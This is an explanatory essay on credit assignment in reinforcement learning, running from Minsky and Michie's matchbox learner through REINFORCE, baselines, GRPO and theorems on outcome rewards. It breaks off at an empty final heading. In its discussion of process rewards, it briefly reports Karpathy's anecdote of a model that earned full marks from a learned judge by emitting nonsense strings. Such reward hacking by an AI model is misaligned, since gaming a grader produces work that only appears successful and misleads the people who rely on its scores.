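# Does general AI need to learn which decisions and strategies caused an outcome?

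## What credit assignment is and what the dispute is about

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. For example, a chess player who resigns on move 40 might review the game and find that a careless knight move on move 23 was to blame. Or the player might find that each move looked reasonable on its own but the plan was bad, because it attacked on one side of the board while leaving the centre open. The result is a loss either way, so the player can't tell from the result alone whether to change one move or a whole way of playing.

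A program that learns chess by playing has the same problem and less information to solve it with. Such programs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The agent's *policy* is the rule, today usually a neural network, it uses to choose its next action. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or a language model's full answer to a maths problem. An *outcome reward* is a single score given at the end of an episode, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

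The simplest way to use an outcome reward is to give every move in the episode the same credit or blame. We call this uniform reward spreading. Some researchers think it cannot be enough for general AI, meaning a system that can learn most of the intellectual work people do, because such a system has to find out which decision or strategy caused the outcome. Others think equal credit already works, given enough attempts and some help from learned estimates of how an episode is going.

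The dispute is about credit over time. A neural network also raises the question of which internal parameters to adjust, but the post *The Credit Assignment Problem* treats that question as largely solved by backpropagation, the standard method for working out each parameter's share of an error. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) compared six published descriptions of the problem of credit over time. They found that the descriptions agree informally, but that there is no settled answer to what credit is mathematically or how it differs from other measures of an action's influence. Their introductory example is a task in which the agent makes several choices but the first one alone determines the reward, so spreading credit evenly would give the later choices as much credit as the first.

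### Minsky's problem and Michie's matchboxes

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised the credit assignment problem by name in his 1961 essay *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that chess has a definite success criterion, but that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each win or loss. Minsky thought a learning system could divide the credit equally, giving each of a million decisions a millionth, in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent of each other. He considered such systems correspondingly weak at solving problems. Where some decisions serve others in a hierarchy, he expected the running times to become "fantastic". He quoted his colleague Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carries enough information about a whole game to permit any learning in the time available. Both men wanted to break the task into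 subgoals and reward the program for reaching each one.

At about the same time, Donald Michie was building a machine that did nearly what Minsky thought inadequate. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described MENACE, a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned noughts and crosses. It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can meet, and each colour of bead stood for a move. To choose a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, tilted it and saw which bead rolled to the front. After a loss, the operator removed the bead that had been played from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the played colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three.

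This example shows one update for a machine that has never played before. MENACE opens in the centre, and the opponent replies on a side square. The game goes on until MENACE has made four moves, and the later positions have no symmetry to reduce the number of different moves.

| MENACE's move | Beads in the box at the start | Chance of the chosen move | Chance after a loss | Chance after a win |
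|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 colours × 4 = 12 | 4/12 = 33% | 3/11 = 27% | 7/15 = 47% |
| 2nd | 4 colours × 3 = 12 | 3/12 = 25% | 2/11 = 18% | 6/15 = 40% |
| 3rd | 5 colours × 2 = 10 | 2/10 = 20% | 1/9 = 11% | 5/13 = 38% |
| 4th | 3 colours × 1 = 3 | 1/3 = 33% | 0/2 = 0% | 4/6 = 67% |

The centre is a sound opening, so if MENACE lost this game, its mistake came later. Its chance of opening in the centre still falls, because the procedure doesn't identify which move was the mistake.

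Each update changes every box used in the game by the same number of beads, but Michie stocked the early boxes more heavily so that their probabilities would change more slowly. He reasoned that a recent choice is probably more responsible for the outcome. So even this very simple machine contained a guess about credit. The guess can go wrong, because a last move that loses once drops to zero beads and never comes back, since a box only gains beads of the colour it has just played.

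Michie's computer version of the scheme made the guess explicit by multiplying the odds of each move by a factor that shrank with distance from the end of the game. An opening move was therefore penalized more for a defeat in five moves than for a defeat in eight. If a move had odds of 2 to 3 and the factor was 2, a win changed the odds to 4 to 3, raising the move's probability from 40% to 57%. When both sides learned, play was close to expert after a few hundred games. A learner facing a random opponent also improved but never became infallible. Michie thought this was almost certainly because the reinforcements were too strong and the program drew conclusions too early. He then modified the program to judge each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a good result for a player who usually lost.

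Noughts and crosses is a tiny game. Michie wrote that the approach works provided someone can list all the choice-points individually, and nobody can do that for chess. MENACE shows that crude credit assignment can produce learning, but it doesn't address Minsky's worry about long tasks with decisions nested inside decisions.

### Late feedback, equal spreading and the unit of credit

Arguments about credit often run together three matters that can vary separately.

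One is when the feedback comes. Under the rules of chess, the official result comes only at the end of the game, but a learner can judge how it is doing before then. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky discussed in the same essay, compared its immediate evaluation of a position with the evaluation it got by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference at every move. The modern version is the *value function*, a learned estimate of the expected final result from a given situation. Richard Sutton, who devised many of the methods of reinforcement learning, explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 with a chess example. When a player captures a piece, the estimated chance of winning goes up, and the increase immediately reinforces the move that won the piece.

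Designers choose separately how the learning rule distributes the feedback, and they can spread it uniformly even where richer feedback is available. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described uniform spreading to Patel in November 2025 as the naive way of doing reinforcement learning, in which the model takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of actions, produces a solution, and gets a grade that becomes the training signal for every action. He added that o1 and R1, early reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, were "ostensibly" trained this way.

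Credit can go to individual steps or to whole strategies. Step-level credit goes to a single move, reasoning step or turn, while strategy-level credit goes to a plan or way of playing. This choice matters, as an old failure described in Minsky's essay shows. R. M. Friedberg tried to have a machine write small programs of 64 instructions. Whenever a program worked, the machine reinforced each instruction in its own location. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took around a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is neither good nor bad apart from its neighbours, so credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

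The same choice later split the field of classifier systems, learning programs made of many small rules, which John Holland began in the 1970s. *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts that Holland's camp credited individual rules. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. This went wrong because some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. A rival camp stopped crediting individual rules and instead kept or discarded whole sets of rules based on their overall results.

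That second approach compared strategies using only overall performance. So someone can believe that general AI must learn which *strategy* worked without believing that it must score every step. Finer-grained credit is also not necessarily better, as Holland's parasitic rules showed.

### The case for finer credit

Patel made the best-known recent statement of the case in *Andrej Karpathy*, his October 2025 interview with the AI researcher, who worked at OpenAI in its early years. Patel described a founder who starts a business and learns only after ten years whether it has succeeded. People would say that she has gained a great deal of wisdom. Patel thought she had learned in a more deliberate way than by becoming slightly more or less likely to repeat everything she did in those ten years, and he asked what the equivalent would be for a machine.

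Karpathy answered that current training has none. In his example, a language model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, and three reach the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in those three attempts. But a successful attempt may include wrong turns, and the model learns to make more of those too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which the training procedure applies to all of that work. He argued that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review which parts went well and which did not.

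Karpathy accurately described how the mechanism works in a single attempt, but he cited no experiment to show how much harm it does. A wrong turn gains probability when it appears in a successful attempt and loses probability when it appears in a failed one, so whether it survives training depends on the balance over many attempts. Although Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", he considered the earlier method of imitating human examples much worse, and reinforcement learning can find solutions that no human would have demonstrated.

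The founder is a harder case for equal credit than the maths problem because she has only one attempt, so she can't average over episodes. But she gets feedback throughout her ten years, such as when customers leave, a product sells or a hire works out badly. Sutton made a similar point when Patel asked him about a ten-year startup the month before. He said a learner takes in far more than its reward, and learns most of what it knows about how the world responds to its actions by watching what happens. Some of the founder's wisdom is therefore knowledge of her trade rather than a result of credit assignment. The example shows that people learn a lot from one long episode, but not how much of that comes from judging past decisions.

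A score for an intermediate step, known as a *process reward*, assigns credit more finely than a score for the final answer alone. When Patel asked about scoring each step, Karpathy said he thought the difficulty was doing it automatically. A final answer can be compared with the correct one, but a partial solution has no such reference, so laboratories use another language model to judge how promising it looks. That judge is itself a network with billions of parameters, and a model that trains against it for long enough will almost certainly find inputs that it wrongly scores highly. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the reward suddenly jumped to near perfect, as though the model had solved all of mathematics. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string absent from the judge's training data, and the judge gave them full marks. Engineers can add the string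 to that data with a score of zero, but the new judge will make similar errors on other inputs. Karpathy guessed that such training might work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

This is a real obstacle, but only for methods that rely on a learned judge. The judge in the anecdote was marking whole solutions, so the weakness affects learned judges whether they mark steps or final answers. Some methods avoid it by assigning credit to individual steps without a judge. For example, they restart from the middle of an attempt and count how often the agent then succeeds.

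The opposing view is that learning requires no separate act of review, because good moves turn up more often in successes than in failures. Giving every move in an attempt equal credit therefore favours the good ones on average, and more attempts reduce the noise. When waiting for the final outcome is too slow, a learned value function can reward progress along the way, which was Sutton's answer about the startup.

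### Three meanings of "needed"

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "needed", which people use in at least three senses.

In the strongest sense of "need", general AI is impossible without finer credit assignment. It would have to learn some things that it could never learn by spreading credit uniformly over its decisions, however many attempts it made. A mathematical proof or a counterexample would settle this claim. Sutskever rejected a similar claim when he told Patel that anything one can do with a value function one can do without, "just more slowly". He was speaking only of value functions, and he offered this as a belief, not a proof.

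A weaker claim is that general AI would be *unaffordable* without finer credit, because learning would succeed in principle but take more attempts than anyone can pay for. Minsky's point about fantastic running times and Newell's doubts about the time available concern this weaker claim. Whether it is true depends on the task and the price of computing. A thousand machines can make a million one-minute attempts in about 17 hours. But if each attempt takes ten years and nobody can simulate it, no amount of money makes a million attempts practical. Sutskever illustrates what a value function saves with an agent that spends a thousand steps on a line of thought and then sees that it leads nowhere. A value function lets the agent mark down the original decision immediately, well before it has a finished solution to be graded.

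The weakest claim is that systems without finer credit assignment are less efficient than people. They still succeed, at a cost somebody can afford, but they need hundreds of attempts where a person needs one or two. Karpathy's remarks mostly support this version. He expected perhaps three to five more major changes to the training algorithms, but he did not argue that the existing ones must fail.

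If models learn less efficiently than people, that alone would not show that poor credit assignment is the cause. Sutskever thought value functions would help, but he considered it a more fundamental problem that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to new situations. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever attributed this partly to an internal sense of how well the driving is going, which is a kind of value function, and partly to how fast teenagers learn anything. He also acknowledged that evolution may have supplied much of the necessary eyesight and coordination. That explanation works less well for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

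## How equal credit for every move still produces learning

Michie's matchbox machine learned noughts and crosses by adjusting its beads for every move of a finished game, good and bad alike. Almost thirty years later, Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics of a similar rule for neural networks, which he called REINFORCE. It is the simplest *policy gradient* method, a type of training that makes actions more or less likely in proportion to the credit they receive. Williams proved that its updates point towards higher expected reward on average. He also reported that it is slow, especially when the reward comes only at the end of an episode, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Most of the debate about equal credit concerns how slow the method is and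 how to speed it up.

### The update in plain steps

A policy can produce a huge number of different episodes. It produces each episode y with probability p(y), and that episode earns the reward R(y). The expected reward is the sum of p(y) × R(y) over every possible episode. Training should change the network's parameters to increase this sum.

A small change in a parameter changes the probabilities of the episodes but not their rewards. So the slope of the expected reward (how fast it rises as the parameter increases) is the slope of p(y) times R(y), again added up over every episode. Nobody can compute that sum for a game of Go or a page of text, because there are far too many episodes. But by a rule of calculus, the slope of log p(y) equals the slope of p(y) divided by p(y). This turns the sum into an average over the episodes that the policy actually produces:

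slope of expected reward = average of R(y) × (slope of log p(y))

A learner can estimate an average by sampling. It plays an episode, receives the reward, and moves each parameter in the direction that makes this episode more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

An episode is a series of moves, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves, each given what came before. (The opponent's replies also affect the probability, but the policy's parameters don't change them, so they drop out of the slope.) The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the update from one episode is:

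R(y) × (slope of log probability of move 1 + the same for move 2 + … + the same for move T)

When there is one final reward, the formula multiplies every move by the same R(y). Equal credit therefore follows directly from the formula, without any extra approximation.

Researchers who train language models often treat a whole answer as one action. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training algorithm for small language models, treats the prompt as the situation, the complete answer as the action and the answer's correctness as the reward. One could instead treat each token as an action. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, showed that both versions give the same update when there is one final reward.

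The two versions differ when some rewards arrive before the answer is finished. If each token is an action, the learner can credit it with only the rewards that come after it. A token can't affect rewards the model has already received, so leaving them out removes only noise. If the whole answer is one action, the learner credits every token with the total reward, including rewards that came before that token.

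Williams described REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between variations in local behaviour and the resulting variations in overall performance. If a move makes no difference to the result, wins and losses follow it as often as they follow its alternatives, so the updates to its probability cancel over many episodes, while the updates for moves that do matter add up.

Being right on average doesn't guarantee that the learner ends up with the best policy. After an unlucky run, it can settle permanently on an inferior action. Williams compared this to a random walk that ends at either of two barriers. Even if the walk drifts towards the good barrier, it sometimes hits the bad one first. He expected learners to fail this way only rarely. In simulations, learners also tended to stop at local optima, meaning policies that no small change improves although a very different policy would do better.

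### One decisive move among many

A simple example shows how much noise equal credit creates. An episode has T choices between left and right, and the policy makes each one by a fair coin toss. Only one particular choice affects the reward, which is 1 for right and 0 for left. The learner subtracts the average reward, 1/2, from each episode's reward, so a success counts as +1/2 and a failure as −1/2.

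Suppose the policy is equally likely to go left or right. With the usual way of turning a network's output into a probability, the slope of the log probability of the chosen move is +1/2 if the policy went right and −1/2 if it went left. The push towards "right" is the adjusted reward times this slope.

For the decisive choice, going right gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and going left gives (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4. So every episode, successful or not, pushes the decisive choice towards "right" by the same amount. For any other choice, the reward doesn't depend on what the policy chose, so the push is +1/4 or −1/4 at random.

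Suppose the learner collects pushes from N episodes before it changes the policy. The pushes on the decisive choice then add up to N/4, while those on each irrelevant choice form a random walk that typically ends about √N/4 from zero. Across an episode's T choices, the combined noise (the square root of the summed squares) is about √(NT)/4. Signal and noise are equal when N is about T, so an episode with 1,000 choices needs about 1,000 repetitions, and one with 100,000 needs about 100,000.

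This is a harsh standard, because it compares the one useful push with all the useless ones combined. Comparing choices individually gives a much better result. With 1,000 choices and 20 episodes, the decisive choice has received a total push of 5, while a typical irrelevant one has moved by about 1.1. The chance that any of the 999 irrelevant choices has moved in the same direction all 20 times is about 1 in 500. So a learner that only needed to identify the decisive choice could do so after about 20 episodes.

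Which standard matters depends on how the learner stores what it has learned. Michie's machine had a separate matchbox for each position. In this example, random changes to the irrelevant choices would do no harm, because those choices don't affect the result. A neural network uses the same parameters for many choices, so noise from the irrelevant ones can disturb the decisive one, along with other things the network has learned.

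### Baselines, advantages and value functions

The 1/2 in the example is a *baseline*, an expected score that the learner subtracts from the reward so that each update depends on how much better or worse the result was than expected. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Left and right are equally likely, so their slopes of +1/2 and −1/2 average to zero, and they still do when both are multiplied by any fixed number. The average is also zero when the probabilities are unequal, because raising the probability of one action must lower the others by the same total. Williams's proof holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken.

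The baseline does reduce the noise. Without it, each success pushes every choice by 1/2 toward whatever the policy happened to do, and failures push nothing. The variance of the irrelevant pushes (the average squared distance from their mean) doubles, and the learner needs about 2T episodes instead of T. If the rewards were 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the task would be the same, but a learner without a baseline would need about 440T. The best choice of baseline didn't follow from Williams's theory, but he reported from extensive experiments that a baseline which adapts to recent results can greatly speed up learning.

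Language model training often uses the average score from several attempts at the same problem as the baseline, as in the common method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds three times, the average is 3/8. Every token in a correct answer gets 5/8 and every token in a wrong answer gets −3/8. The standard version also rescales these numbers. If all eight attempts fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

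A value function can distinguish the moves within an episode, unlike a single average, because its estimate changes as the episode goes on. Suppose the decisive choice in the example is number 400 out of 1,000. A perfect value function would estimate 1/2 until that choice and 1 or 0 after it. If the learner uses it as the baseline, the 600 later choices get no push, because the estimate already equals the final result. The first 399 choices still get random pushes.

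The learner can remove that noise as well by crediting each move with its *advantage*, which is how much it changes the expected result compared with the policy's average action in the same situation. Choice 400 then has an advantage of +1/2 or −1/2 and all the others have zero, so a single episode is enough to find it.

In practice, though, the learner has to estimate the value function from the same wins and losses. If it wrongly estimates that choice 700 matters, that choice gets undeserved credit, and more episodes don't cancel the error until the estimate improves. An inaccurate advantage can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, whereas an inaccurate baseline only adds noise. Still, a value function lets the learner apply what it learned in earlier episodes to similar situations, so it doesn't have to average away the same noise every time.

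### Jang's hundred games

Jang, a robotics researcher who formerly worked at Google, gave an example closer to real training in *Eric Jang*, an interview with Patel about rebuilding DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 to 49. Jang supposed that the extra win came from one better move that the winner happened to find in a single game, and that everything else was ordinary play. A learner that imitates all the winning side's moves then has one useful lesson among 30,000 moves. Jang said it would ideally discard all the others.

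The improvement could not be detected from a score of 51 to 49 alone, because the number of wins in 100 even games varies by about 5 from luck. Jang still thought that a learner could get a meaningful signal from millions of games, as long as it had some way to cancel the effect of neutral moves. Baselines and advantages are designed to do that. AlphaGo avoided much of the problem by searching ahead at every move and training its network on the improved choice.

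Jang also said in the interview that the noise grows with the square of an episode's length when each token counts as a separate action, and that this is why developers treat a whole answer as one action. He withdrew both statements in a written correction. The noise depends on the length of the answer, regardless of how it is divided into actions. Developers score whole answers because they have no good way to score single tokens and because properties such as "the code passes its tests" belong to the complete answer.

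The variance grows with the square of T only in the worst case. The update is a sum of T pushes, so its variance is the sum of the T separate variances plus a term for each of the T(T−1)/2 pairs, which measures whether the two pushes tend to rise and fall together. If they don't, as in the left-or-right example, the pair terms are zero and the variance grows in proportion to T. If every pair rises and falls together, the variance grows with T², so an answer ten times as long has up to a hundred times the variance instead of ten times.

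### When a strategy is itself a choice

So far, the learner has only had to find one move. A second example shows that equal credit can sometimes also work when the plan is to blame, without a separate step in which the learner compares whole strategies.

At the start of an episode, the policy picks plan A or plan B by a fair coin toss. Plan A wins 60% of the time and plan B wins 40%. Hundreds of further moves follow, and each gets the same credit as the choice of plan. With a baseline of 1/2, each episode pushes the choice of plan by 1/4, towards A if A wins or B loses, and towards B otherwise. The push goes towards A in 60% of episodes, so it averages 0.05 towards A, with a spread of about 0.25 from one episode to the next.

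The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 episodes it is about 0.025, so the average push of 0.05 is two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for treating a difference as real. The number of later moves doesn't enter the calculation, so an episode with 100 moves and one with 100,000 moves both need about 100 repetitions, although the longer ones take much more computation.

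This supports the claim that ordinary training already credits strategies. Plan A gets credit for everything that tends to follow from it, even though the learner never explicitly compares plans. Language models often state a plan in words, such as saying they will try a proof by contradiction. Training treats those words like any other tokens and makes them more likely if the attempts that contain them succeed more often.

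The claim depends on the plan coming up repeatedly as a choice the network can recognise, and it is weaker when the policy rarely tries the plan. This table uses the same two plans and win rates and varies only how often the policy picks plan A.

| Chance of picking plan A | Episodes needed for two standard errors | Times the policy tries plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 100 | 50 |
| 10% | about 280 | 28 |
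| 1% | about 2,500 | 25 |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 | 25 |

The learner needs at least 25 or so trials of the better plan in every case, and if the policy rarely tries that plan, getting them takes thousands of other episodes. If the policy never tries the plan, training on final results cannot teach it. A smaller advantage also takes more episodes to learn. If plan A won only 51% of the time and plan B 49%, the learner would need about 10,000 episodes even if it chose each plan half the time.

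Some strategies are never chosen in a single decision. Suppose a strategy requires ten separate decisions that only work together, and the policy makes each by a coin toss. All ten come out right in one episode out of 1,024, on average. If one earlier coin toss settled all ten, the policy would try the strategy in half of its episodes. A network can sometimes develop such a shortcut by itself, because one internal feature may influence many moves, and training then strengthens it. But the update doesn't guarantee that such a feature exists.

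With equal credit, the credit a plan gets also depends on how well the policy currently carries it out. Plan B might win 80% of the time after practice but only 40% at first. Training would move the policy towards plan A, so plan B would get less practice and the learner might never find out how well it could work.

The founder who runs one company for ten years is the extreme case, because she has only one episode to learn from. If she were choosing between plans A and B, the result of that episode would have a 60% chance of pushing her towards the better one, which is hardly better than guessing.

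### How much information one result contains

We can measure the weakness of a final result by how little information it contains, as well as by its noise. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward contains at most one bit, however long the episode was. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that in programming, a failed test shows the learner that the program is wrong, but not where or why.

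Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, turned this into an estimate in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can guess much of this from context, so Ord put the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a rough check, he assumed GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, or about 3 bits of storage per token.

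For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed a pass-or-fail reward and answers of more than 10,000 tokens, based on the lengths DeepSeek reported for its R1 model. That gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He summarised the loss of information as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for each hour of training.

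Patel argued in *Eric Jang* that the result of an attempt usually provides less than one bit of information. A result is informative only if it was hard to predict. At a 50% success rate each attempt yields a full bit, but at 1% it yields about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and learns little from another failure. He gave the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". Pre-training gives the model the word "blue" and shows how far off it was. Under reinforcement learning, the model would have to guess words one at a time and would need something like 100,000 guesses to find the right one. Patel thought that models spend most of their training at low success rates, where this problem is worst.

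Developers avoid the worst of this problem by starting from a pre-trained model. For example, one model had a 76% success rate on a set of school maths problems before any reinforcement learning, so it would get about 0.8 bits of information from each attempt. Patel's argument is much stronger for problems that the pre-trained model almost never solves.

A more basic objection is that these estimates count bits regardless of what the bits are about. In the left-or-right example, 20 episodes were plenty because picking out one decisive choice among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, and each episode supplies one bit. Ord acknowledged this limitation. He wrote that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, that partial scores could raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, and that much of the information in internet text is of little use to anyone, while information about success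 at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few parameters they could train and still improve a model's reasoning. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only 13 new numbers that adjust its existing weights. With GRPO and a reward for the correct final answer, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, the score reached only 83%.

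The 13 numbers take up 208 bits. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each, or 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than even a very inefficient learner needed to fill 208. Morris and colleagues explained the difference between the two methods much as Williams explained REINFORCE. Features of an answer that affect the reward are repeatedly associated with it, while everything else averages out. A model that imitates written solutions has no reward to separate the features that matter from the rest, so training pushes it to store them all.

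Some of the first gain may have come from learning how to present an answer, because in the paper's second test set-up the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before this training. Six harder maths benchmarks give better evidence. Their average score rose from 40% to 50% when training changed only 13 numbers, and to 55% when it could change all 7.6 billion parameters. But 13 numbers can hardly contain new mathematics. They more likely bring out abilities the model already had from pre-training, so the result doesn't show that one bit per episode is enough to teach something new.

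*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post replying to Ord and Patel, offers another test of bit-counting. A developer can take the answers a model produced during reinforcement learning and train a model to imitate them token by token. By Ord's measure, this should be far more efficient because every token now carries a signal. According to the post, it doesn't bring gains of several orders of magnitude. If so, most of those extra bits have little to do with getting the answer right.

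Ord guessed that the shortage of information makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrow. Models would become very good at the tasks developers train them on, but would gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pre-training. He did not test this hypothesis.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning brings little improvement for the computing it uses. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that such estimates rest on little data. Even if the estimate is right, low information per episode would not fully explain it. A fixed shortage of information would multiply the training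 needed for every improvement by the same factor, whereas Ord's figures describe improvements that become harder and harder to get. Answers that grow longer during training could explain some of that increasing difficulty, because they spread each result over more tokens.

The one-bit limit comes from using a pass-or-fail reward, which *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, calls a design choice. The post calculates that if developers reward individual tokens instead, the most information an episode can provide grows in proportion to its length. Jang wrote in his correction that such rewards would greatly reduce the noise, but, like Karpathy, he thought developers had no reliable way to produce them.

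## What has been proved about learning from final outcomes

Theorists have worked out how many extra episodes a learner needs if it sees only a total score at the end instead of a reward after every step. Their theorems restrict the feedback but not how the algorithm uses it. In the positive results below, the algorithm uses the totals to estimate what each step was worth. These results therefore don't prove that spreading the reward uniformly over the steps is enough.

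The theorems share a set-up in which an episode has H steps. At each step, the learner is in some *state* (its current situation) and picks an action. Each combination of state and action has its own average reward, and the outcome is the sum of the rewards received.

### Working back from totals to steps

The simplest case is a task small enough to list every state and action in a table. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that knows which state-action pairs it visited but receives only the total reward, so each episode gives it one equation. Suppose an episode that visits pairs X and Y earns 1.0, one that visits Y and Z earns 0.5, and one that visits X and Z earns 0.7. The only solution is X = 0.6, Y = 0.4 and Z = 0.1. Real rewards are noisy, so the algorithm uses least squares to find the set of rewards that best fits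 all the totals.

Efroni and colleagues measured performance by regret, the reward lost over K episodes of H steps compared with always following the best policy. With S states and A actions, their most practical algorithms have regret of at most about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that S × A is at least H. With a reward after every step, the best possible guarantee is about H√(SAK). Both bounds grow with √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero in both settings.

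The first guarantee is larger by a factor of S^(3/2)A√H. To bring the average loss down to the same level, the learner may need S³A²H times as many episodes, which is the square of that factor. This multiplier is polynomial, meaning that it grows as a power of the size of the task and doesn't multiply with every added step, but it can still be large. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, it is 320,000. This figure compares two guarantees, and Efroni and colleagues left open how much a better algorithm could reduce the number of episodes needed.

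They also noted that REINFORCE, which gives every move equal credit, can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H if exploration is difficult. In a corridor with 20 junctions, where a wrong turn at any of them ends the episode with no reward, a policy that turns at random reaches the end about once in a million attempts and learns nothing from the others. An algorithm that records what it has tried can return to the furthest junction it has reached and take the untried turn, so it needs about 20 episodes.

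REINFORCE does badly in the corridor because it explores poorly, not because it assigns credit poorly. Giving it a reward after every step wouldn't help if all the rewards before the last one were zero. Efroni and colleagues conjectured that REINFORCE would need only polynomially many episodes if it also received a bonus for exploring.

### What the data has to cover

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when a learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes, episode reward totals are nearly as useful as step rewards. Their method fits a reward function to the totals in half of the episodes, uses it to fill in a reward for every step in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

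The theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can mislead the learner about a policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy:

error in the estimated value of π ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C(π) measures *coverage*. Each state-action pair at each step has a ratio, which is how often π would meet it divided by how often the recorded episodes contain it. C(π) is the largest of these ratios.

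To get the error below ε, the learner therefore needs about H³ × C × log(M/δ) / ε² episodes, where C is the largest C(π) among the policies it might choose. Common algorithms that see every step reward need a number proportional to C/ε², so seeing only totals increases the number of episodes needed by a factor polynomial in H. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates, that one policy produced all the episodes independently, and that the state includes everything relevant to what happens next.

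*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step example to show why coverage matters. At the first step, the learner gets the same reward whatever it does. At the second step, the learner chooses action 1 or action 2. It knows that one of two reward functions is correct, but not which one.

| Reward function | First step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
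|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose every recorded episode uses action 2. Each total is 0.39, which fits both functions, so the learner can't tell whether action 1 would be better or worse. More episodes of the same kind won't help. The strategy "use action 1" is missing from the data, so its coverage number is infinite. If one recorded episode in 100 used action 1, the number would be 100. With step rewards, the learner could tell which function is correct even without episodes that use action 1, because the first step earns 0.20 under one function and nothing under the other.

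Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough for the data to cover single steps. A requirement that the data contain whole strategies would be much harder to meet. Suppose a task has 20 steps with a choice between left and right at each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. If the recorded policy chose by coin toss, "right" appears at any given step in half the episodes, and the coverage number for "always go right" is 2. But the complete sequence of 20 rights appears only once in about a million episodes.

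This is surprising because the learner could overestimate the reward for an early step, underestimate it for a later one, and still get every total right. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out, and the data contains all four combinations. If the learner overestimates the reward for only one of the routes in, no change to its estimates for the routes out can correct the totals for both. It can overestimate both routes in and underestimate both routes out by the same amount, but that doesn't change which route looks best.

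The argument is much less reassuring for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two answers that differ in one word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledged, when discussing a method that trains on preferences between answers, that covering the single steps then amounts to covering whole answers. The theorem still holds, but it can require an astronomically large number of episodes, as can the usual guarantees for step rewards. Jia and colleagues suggested that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. The theorem supports that more strongly for tasks where different episodes often reach the same state.

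### Where the gap becomes exponential

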